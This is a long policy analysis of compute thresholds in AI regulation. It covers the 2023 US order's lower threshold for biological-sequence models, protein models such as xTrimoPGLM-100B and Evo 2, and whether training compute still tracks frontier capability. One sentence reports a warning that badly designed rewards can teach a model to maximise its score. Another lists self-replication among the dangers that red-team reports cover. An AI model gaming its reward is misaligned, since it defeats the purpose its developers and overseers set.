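The EU's compute thresholds leave out models that design proteins. President Biden's 2023 order covered them through its lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or meant to. Each company had to tell the government about:

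- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept them safe;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team results on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

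The order required companies to report their tests and security measures, but not to run tests or adopt any measures. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies into doing both, because a company that had done nothing would look irresponsible to the regulator. That is plausible for a large AI company with a reputation to protect in Washington, but less so for a university laboratory that gives its model away.

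The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act includes a power to demand information, so the order needed no new legislation, but the government had to justify the reports as part of a study of the defence industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and gave four reasons for it. The first three were that military suppliers would need access to advanced models, that the models had to be reliable, and that they had to withstand cyberattacks. The fourth, that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use models to develop weapons, is the only one that gives the government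 much reason to ask about a protein model.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

The order also set an interim threshold for hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. This helped the government check on developers of the largest general models, since a cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 in 17 minutes. A cluster a hundredth of the size, which nobody had to report, would reach it in about 28 hours.

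The order left a similar gap for cloud computing. It directed the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold for those reports was 10^26 operations, with no lower figure for biology.

### A definition that biological models barely fit

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that meets all of these conditions. It is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

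Few biological models would meet all of these conditions. A model trained only on protein sequences has learned from one narrow kind of data, and although it might do many jobs within biology, it can't write a letter or fix a computer program. It may also be too small. Training a model with 5 billion parameters on 3.4 trillion tokens would take just over 10^23 operations, enough to pass the biological threshold, but the definition requires far more parameters.

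Lawyers could read the interim thresholds in two ways. If a model had to exceed a threshold and also meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data, the biological threshold would have applied to almost nothing, because data that is primarily biological sequences is hardly broad. If exceeding a threshold was enough, the biological threshold would have had a real effect, but the order would have required reports on models outside its own definition.

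The second reading is probably better. The interim clause covers "any model" above the thresholds, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a text with no effect. The word "potential" in "potential dual-use foundation models" also suggests that the drafters wanted the thresholds to pick out models for a closer look before anyone knew what they could do. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI, also treats models above either threshold as subject to reporting.

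The proposed rule kept the mismatch. Its introduction described reports on dual-use foundation models that met the department's technical conditions, but the draft regulation applied to any training run above 10^26 operations. The difference hardly matters for general models, since almost any model trained at that scale will be trained on broad data. But whether the developer of a biological model had to report at all could have depended on which reading applied.

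### Why biology got a lower threshold

Neither the order nor the proposed rule gives a reason for the figure of 10^23. The most likely explanation is that biological models are much smaller than general ones and the harm people fear from them is unusually severe.

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have been far above the training compute of every known biological model. Protein models would also have had difficulty reaching it, because there isn't enough data. Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens if each amino acid (the building block of a protein) counts as one token. By the 6ND formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would have to process about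 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which means going through all those sequences about 120 times.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) called 10^23 operations "the current frontier" for biological models. On that view, the order set each threshold near the scale of the largest models in its field. But the order was stricter on biology relative to the state of each field. When Biden signed it, the general threshold was above every publicly known model, while one biological model was already six times over its threshold.

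*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, warns that future biological design tools could help people develop more harmful or entirely new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A regulator might reasonably want early notice of such tools even if the chance of disaster is small. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, interprets the order's biosecurity measures as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern.

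The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone still has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to produce a pathogen, and that the design may not work. The 2023 order also included measures on DNA synthesis, so its drafters weren't relying on model reports alone.

A witness in Canada's parliament explained the lower threshold more simply, saying that a model trained on biological sequences needs less compute to learn how to make a bioweapon (openparliament.ca). That claim goes too far, because a protein model can produce a sequence but doesn't give instructions for growing, storing or spreading a pathogen. A better argument is that a specialised model might need less compute than a general one to help with one step, designing a biological molecule.

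Heim and Koessler were unsure about a compute threshold for biology. They thought data quality mattered much more for specialised biological tools, and that there was little research on whether such tools become more capable with more compute. They also worried that a low threshold would cover too many developers. At their estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many universities and start-ups could afford.

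### Training data in place of purpose

The biological threshold makes the order's reporting rule a hybrid regime, though the rule uses the developer's training data as a proxy for the model's application.

Training data has some advantages over intended purpose as a test. A developer knows before training starts what data it will use, just as it knows the compute, and it can't change the answer by describing the model differently. Data also suits scientific models, which researchers often put to new uses. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which its makers built to predict protein shapes. Researchers later adapted it to predict whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein would disrupt the protein's function. A rule based on stated purpose would have to account for each adaptation, whereas the original model's training data stays the same.

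The disadvantage is that "biological sequence data" covers nearly all of biology. Only about 2 per cent of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, one of the main databases, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. The order treated a model trained on plant enzymes the same as one trained on human viruses.

That difference can affect what a model can do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes a test in which the developers of ESM3, a large protein model, compared a version trained without sequences resembling potentially dangerous viral proteins with one trained with them. Removing the data made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but did little harm to its performance on other proteins. A developer that took this precaution would have had the same reporting duty as one that didn't, although it could have described the precaution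 in its report.

The test also missed some models that the order's drafters presumably cared about. The definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions both chemical and biological weapons, but a model trained on chemical data would have needed more than 10^26 operations to be covered. The same threshold applied to a general model even if a large minority of its training data was biological.

### xTrimoPGLM-100B

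The biological model already over the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B. It is a protein language model, which means that it learns to predict missing amino acids in a protein much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, report that it has 100 billion parameters and that they trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

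Chen and colleagues' model used six times as much training compute as the biological threshold, but less than a hundredth of the general one. They trained it on 768 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined peak speed of about 2.4 × 10^17 operations a second. The order's threshold for clusters was about 400 times higher, so the hardware wouldn't have triggered a report.

The model beat the previous best methods on 15 of 18 benchmarks, which covered protein structure, interactions, function and properties such as stability. It is therefore a strong scientific tool, but the benchmarks did not measure whether it could help anyone make a weapon.

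A report on the model would probably not have settled that question. The model's developers could have described the training run, which Epoch AI dates from January to June 2023, with more training planned. They would have had little to report about protecting the weights, because they have since put them online for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that the developers of most biological models in its dataset had done the same.

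A report might also have contained no red-team results. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in December 2024 that there were very few public methods for assessing the risks of biological models. Many tests for language models consist of questions, which a protein model can't answer. The centre suggested reusing scientific benchmarks, as ESM3's developers had done, because predicting which virus variants will evade a vaccine is useful to both vaccine designers and attackers. But a company that had run such a benchmark purely for science might not have considered it a red-team test. A report on xTrimoPGLM-100B would mainly have informed the government that the model existed.

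It is also unclear whether the developers would have had to report. They came mainly from Tsinghua University in Beijing and BioMap Research, which Epoch AI describes as a China-based company, but several did the work as interns at BioMap in California. The order may therefore not have applied to the only biological model known to be above the lower threshold in 2023.

### Models near the threshold, and later ones above it

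Epoch AI collected data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models and found more than a dozen within a factor of ten of the threshold, from universities as well as companies. One of the closest was Meta's ESM2-15B, which has 15 billion parameters and, according to Chen and colleagues, was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives an estimate of 9 × 10^22 operations, 10 per cent below the threshold. An error within the European Commission's 30 per cent tolerance for such estimates could put the model on either side.

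The study also found that the compute used for biological models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successors of the dozen or so models near the threshold would have crossed it within about a year.

At least two later models crossed the lower threshold. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives the training compute of Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model, as 2.25 × 10^24 operations. It calls Evo 2 double the size of ESM3 Large, a closed commercial model. If that comparison refers to compute, ESM3 Large took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

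| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the biological threshold | Share of the general threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | 2022 | About 9 × 10^22 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 0.6% |
| ESM3 Large | June 2024 | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 | 2.25% |

The largest biological models grew more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. If compute had grown eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B onwards, the largest biological model of February 2025 would have used about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, seven times as much as Evo 2. This comparison slightly understates the growth, because xTrimoPGLM-100B was unusually large for its time. All four models remained far below 10^26 operations, so a general threshold alone would have missed them.

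Of the models in the table, ESM3 Large is the clearest example of one the order should have covered. It came out while the order was in force, and its training compute was well over the threshold if its training data counted as primarily biological sequences. Evo 2 came out a month after the order was revoked, though its developers had presumably done much of the training before then.

### The separate survey

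On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The rule it proposed that September would have replaced this single survey with regular reports.

Under the draft, a company that planned to exceed 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify the department and then answer its questions within 30 days. For the next seven quarters after reporting, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm that each quarter. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year.

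The draft didn't cover biological models above the lower threshold. In its request for comments, the department wrote that they "will be addressed in a separate survey", without giving a date or a reason.

One possible reason is that the lower threshold would have required answers from smaller organisations. US agencies must analyse how a proposed rule affects small organisations unless they certify that the effect won't be significant. The department could easily certify this for a threshold of 10^26, which only rich technology companies could reach. Certifying it would have been much harder for a threshold that costs about $70,000 to reach and that university laboratories were already approaching.

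The order was also unclear about universities. It required "companies" to report on models, but required companies, individuals and other organisations to report on computing clusters. The proposed rule resolved this by defining a company broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres, but it left out the lower threshold for biological models.

There is no clear public sign that the department ever issued the separate survey. It may have sent one directly to a handful of developers, since the Defense Production Act generally keeps the answers confidential. Whether it did matters because the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports but didn't itself oblige any developer to submit them. Unless the department asked about biological models in the January survey or another one, their developers didn't have to report, and the lower threshold may never have produced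 a report.

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, asked for public comments on how to assess and reduce the risks of biological models (NIST, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, 2024). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that a biological model deserved scrutiny if it met any one of three conditions: its developers claimed capabilities of concern, it was trained on highly sensitive data, or its training used more than 10^23 operations. The centre also wanted the government to revisit the compute figure regularly as the frontier moved and training became more efficient.

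The government never revised the figure. The department kept 10^23 in its proposed rule, although it did propose a new networking speed in the definition of a large cluster. The rule was still a proposal when the new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

### US rules since the revocation

None of the main US rules for AI developers since then has a separate threshold for biological models. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 16 July 2026, Congress had passed no law giving the government broad authority over AI or its use in biology. The bills it describes mostly concern DNA synthesis, biological data, automated laboratories and assessments of biological threats, and it mentions no compute threshold in any of them.

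The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois partly address biological weapons, but they would not cover Evo 2, which is too specialised and was trained with too little compute.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns cybersecurity instead, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* describes it as light-touch. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a commentary on LessWrong, the order directed agencies to use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order replaces the compute threshold with a capability threshold, but only for cyber capabilities.

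Other federal measures since late 2024 cover different activities related to biology. The Treasury's biological threshold puts duties on investors. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on certain laboratory instruments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) cites the combination of biotechnology with AI as part of the reason. A May 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to revise the policies on dangerous pathogen research and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but as of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether the office had done so.

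Some experts still want the government to examine biological models directly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues in its guide to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that a very small number of these models pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems, and it wants CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate that small group. AI companies, life scientists and others asked Congress instead, in an open letter in June 2026, for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment to make them. That would put the duty on the sellers, whatever model a customer had used to design the sequence.

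## Does training compute still identify the most capable general-purpose models?

The 2023 order set its general threshold at 10^26 operations, above every publicly known model. That made sense if the most capable models of the next few years would need more compute than that, but some did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish wrote that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had taken far fewer operations.

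Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that compute measures risk only indirectly. Their first disagreement is over whether compute still identifies the general-purpose models that most need a closer look.

### Why capability rises with compute

With more training compute, a developer can use more parameters, more data, or both. The model can learn more patterns, so it makes fewer prediction errors. It is harder to measure how much more capable the model becomes, because any one benchmark is useful only after models stop scoring close to zero and before they score close to full marks.

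*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that the model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

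To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had built with the same methods and data. They then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Only three model families had enough data, all Meta's (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

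So among models built the same way, compute is a good guide to capability. It is less reliable when a regulator compares models from different years or companies, because b also changes.

### How fast the compute bill falls

As algorithmic efficiency rises, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image-recognition model, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

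Ho and colleagues found a faster rate for the more recent models in their data, with b rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year, so the compute itself falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it improves 216-fold over three years. A capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would then take about 5 × 10^23 in late 2026. A developer that uses 10^26 operations today would get what took about 2 × 10^28 in 2023, so if legislators leave a compute threshold unchanged, the level of capability it corresponds to rises every year.

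The sixfold figure is very uncertain, though, and compounding makes the uncertainty worse:

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in late 2026 for a 10^26 capability of late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure in Ho and colleagues' range | 1× (no fall) | 10^26 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× | 2 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from LLaMA 2 | 4× | 1.6 × 10^24 |
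| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Highest figure in Ho and colleagues' range | 50× | 8 × 10^20 |

The extremes differ by a factor of 125,000, mostly because k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, although the gains might be larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. Their data end in 2025, so the last year of the calculation is an extrapolation.

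No legislature could pick a new threshold from that table, but the problem is clear even if the sixfold figure is wrong. At the slow rate from image recognition, the compute needed for the same performance would still have fallen to a fifth in three years.

Ho and colleagues' data suggest that nearly half of recent progress in frontier capability came from using more training compute. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for about 0.3 of that. The remaining 0.25 matches a 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler cited for the largest runs.

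Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, yet he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because companies find better methods by running experiments, which take a lot of compute. A threshold on the compute used to train a finished model doesn't count those experiments.

### Distillation

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the sixfold estimate because part of these models' ability comes from the compute used to train the larger model they were distilled from.

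Suppose a company trains a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a smaller one with 2 × 10^25. Only the parent exceeds a threshold of 10^26, even if the smaller model does most jobs nearly as well. The company has still trained a model above the threshold, and the regulator knows about it. But if a rival buys access to the parent and uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train its own model on the parent's answers, the rival has never trained a model above the threshold.

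### Reinforcement learning

Developers judge pretraining by "pretraining loss", the model's prediction error when pretraining ends, where lower is better. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable without changing this loss.

Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that uses Ho and colleagues' method. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the results for four OpenAI models:

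| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical after pre-training, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four, yet it scores 12 points less than o3. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pre-training loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

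This is strong evidence against any rule that counts only pre-training compute, including the one Heim and Koessler recommend. It is weaker evidence against counting all training compute, because the figures don't include the compute used for reinforcement learning. A full count would move o3 up the ranking if its reinforcement learning used a great deal of compute, but no way of counting training compute would help if it used little.

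Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter commentary on OpenAI's published figures, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart. Except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, at a fitted rate of 0.156 per year compared with 0.022 before.

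A loss curve can't show whether more compute or better methods caused that change. The measurements also come from a small set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, so they may apply more to code than to language in general.

### Compute spent on answering

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. None of this counts as training compute, and the user or a company that builds on the model can often choose how much compute to use.

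Ho and colleagues score o1-mini, the small OpenAI model that Ball and Ramakrishnan use as their main example, at 2.16 with a high reasoning setting. GPT-4.5, a far larger model, scores lower, at 2.09.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster around April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models combine reinforcement learning with longer answers, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

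### What this does to a threshold of 10^26

The laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26, and Anthropic's disclosure means that they can miss models at or near the frontier. They would probably still cover Anthropic, because McCandlish said "most" models, not all, and a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. But the laws define catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a very capable model below the threshold can escape many of their requirements even when its developer is covered.

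The way the laws count compute could change whether some models are covered. McCandlish's figure was for a single training run, whereas the state laws also count later reinforcement learning and other material changes. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model, then releases three successive versions, each adding 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the one before. Their totals are 7.5 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26. The third is a frontier model in all three states, although no single run came near the threshold.

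That won't bring a model under the state laws if it is far below their threshold, as McCandlish said many are. A model trained with a total of 2 × 10^25 operations would need five times as much compute to reach the states' threshold of 10^26. But it would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU is better placed than the states to cover such models. Anthropic hasn't said which of its models fall between the two thresholds.

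### Lower the line, move it, or add a second way in

Some supporters respond by proposing a lower threshold. Pistillo and colleagues had already suggested a buffer for improvements after pre-training, which they put at 5 to 30 times the compute. Dividing 10^26 operations by those factors gives a threshold between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. This would catch many more capable models at a tolerable regulatory burden.

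If the threshold were lowered at the sixfold rate to hold capability at its 2023 level, it would now be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for such a run would cost about $320,000. A regulator would again have to examine an enormous number of ordinary models, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

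The second reply is to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. The experts who advised the Commission in 2025 described setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. This avoids burdening old and unremarkable models as chips get cheaper, but it works only while the leading companies get similar results from similar amounts of compute. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the law might no longer cover an equally capable model that a more efficient competitor had already trained with less compute.

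Heim and Koessler would give the third reply, that compute was only meant as a first filter, with capability tests to follow. This addresses the complaint that compute doesn't measure danger, but not the complaint that efficient models fall below the threshold, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the tests. A first filter can be crude if its mistakes are mostly false alarms, so the compute threshold has to be fairly low.

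A compute threshold is probably most defensible if it is fairly low and paired with another way to cover models, such as the EU's power to designate them or a test based on the developer's research spending. Compute would still give early notice of the largest training runs, but the law wouldn't depend on it to identify other capable models.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not go past each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. He meant this as a way to pace development, but a legislature could also use pretraining loss to decide which models a law covers. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, thought Pachocki's approach was much better than using compute alone because efficiency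 gains have driven so much of the recent acceleration.

Pre-training loss reflects better algorithms, which a FLOP count can't. It is also available before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the loss, and that a limit on pre-training might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

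### What federal lawmakers propose to use

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 uses classified tests of cyber abilities instead of compute to identify "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the level of ability that qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development.

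The director can change the cutoff without new legislation, and developers can't easily train a model to do badly on tests they haven't seen. But a developer can't tell on its own whether its model qualifies. That is acceptable here because the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A secret definition would be very hard to defend in a law that imposes fines.

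The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still uses training compute to define a frontier model. Its definition is much like the one in California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and the same way of counting. The bill then sorts the developers of such models by size over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

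A developer's size matters only after it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model just below 10^26 operations would not be covered. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be a frontier developer if it crossed the threshold, but not a large one, because the bill requires both revenue and spending for that category.

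Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, but could only raise them. Only Congress could lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the new bill text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

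The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced in July, covers a system if the computing used to train it would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A dollar threshold goes out of date even faster than a FLOP threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. On the price trend they cited, it would now buy about 3 × 10^26. The revenue test also excludes newly released systems, however capable, because they have no revenue from the previous year.

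A 2025 Senate bill is the most rigid of the group. It would cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

Two proposals from the first week of December 2026 would give the government much stronger powers, so their scope matters more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval to release advanced models. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal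 use or release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Compute is an obvious candidate. So even if lawmakers stop using compute to decide who is covered, they may still want to measure it to control the pace of development. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold in that time.

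### Testing for capability directly

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems. If a model can break into a well-defended network, the threshold covers it whether that ability came from a huge training run, a clever algorithm, a parent model or long reasoning.

The drawback is that someone has to measure the capability, and good tests of dangerous abilities are slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps, and evaluators compare the success of those who have access to the model with that of those who don't. This measures the danger much more directly than a FLOP count does, but nobody would do it for every new model. A law based on capability therefore still needs a first filter to select models for testing. Executive Order 14409 avoids this need by relying on developers to volunteer their models.

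Results also depend on how evaluators run the test. According to Ho and colleagues, the prompt, the software around the model and the compute allowed for answering can all change a benchmark score a lot. A model might score below the threshold with an hour to work and above it with a day. Legislators would have to specify the test conditions and update them as people found better ways to use the same model.

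A single overall score would be simpler but could miss models that are unusually strong in one area. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involved images. A law aimed at cyberattacks should use tests of cyber abilities, as the June order does, and a law aimed at several dangers needs several tests.

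Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that there is no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. This matters less for a threshold, because a regulator only has to decide whether a model is above or below a certain level, just as an examiner can fail a candidate without knowing whether 60 is twice as good as 30. It is a serious problem for the SAFE draft's limits on the rate of growth, because comparing rates requires a unit that means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

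The objection about timing has the least satisfactory answer. Developers can forecast some test results, and tests before internal use, as in the SAFE draft, would come earlier than tests before release. Earlier testing matters because companies use models long before the public can. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of its best public model. But even tests before internal use come too late to protect the weights during training, so a law meant to protect them at that stage must still rely on planned compute or the developer's size.

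Heim and Koessler's rule that a crude metric should trigger only light duties therefore still holds. Capability is the better basis for requiring a licence or banning a release, while training compute is the better basis for notification and security requirements, provided the threshold is low enough to catch efficient models.

### The data that would settle it

Much of this dispute continues because outsiders lack basic facts. For each leading model, they would need to know how much compute went into pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any parent model, all counted in the same way. They would also need capability scores from tests that fix the amount of compute a model can use to answer.

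With those figures, a regulator could check a threshold by taking the 20 most capable models released in a given half-year and counting how many were below 10^26, 10^25 or any other line. Compute would still be a good filter if the threshold missed one or two of them, but not if it missed eight. The regulator could also see which way of counting compute gave the fewest misses, and so whether it is worth including parent models or synthetic data.

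The sixfold estimate rests on twelve Llama models, a weak basis for a number that could determine where a law applies. To narrow the range around it, researchers would need several current models of different sizes built with the same methods, including the same reinforcement learning. Developers probably have much of this data already, because they train smaller versions of their models.

Companies have reasons not to publish this information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. Companies have become somewhat more open since the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company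 allocates its compute.

A regulator could get the rest of this information in confidence. The EU's AI Office is best placed to do so, because it already receives compute estimates for models above 10^25 operations and can demand more information. It would also have to ask about models below that threshold to find out whether the threshold is in the wrong place.

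## Does training compute predict risk in biological models?

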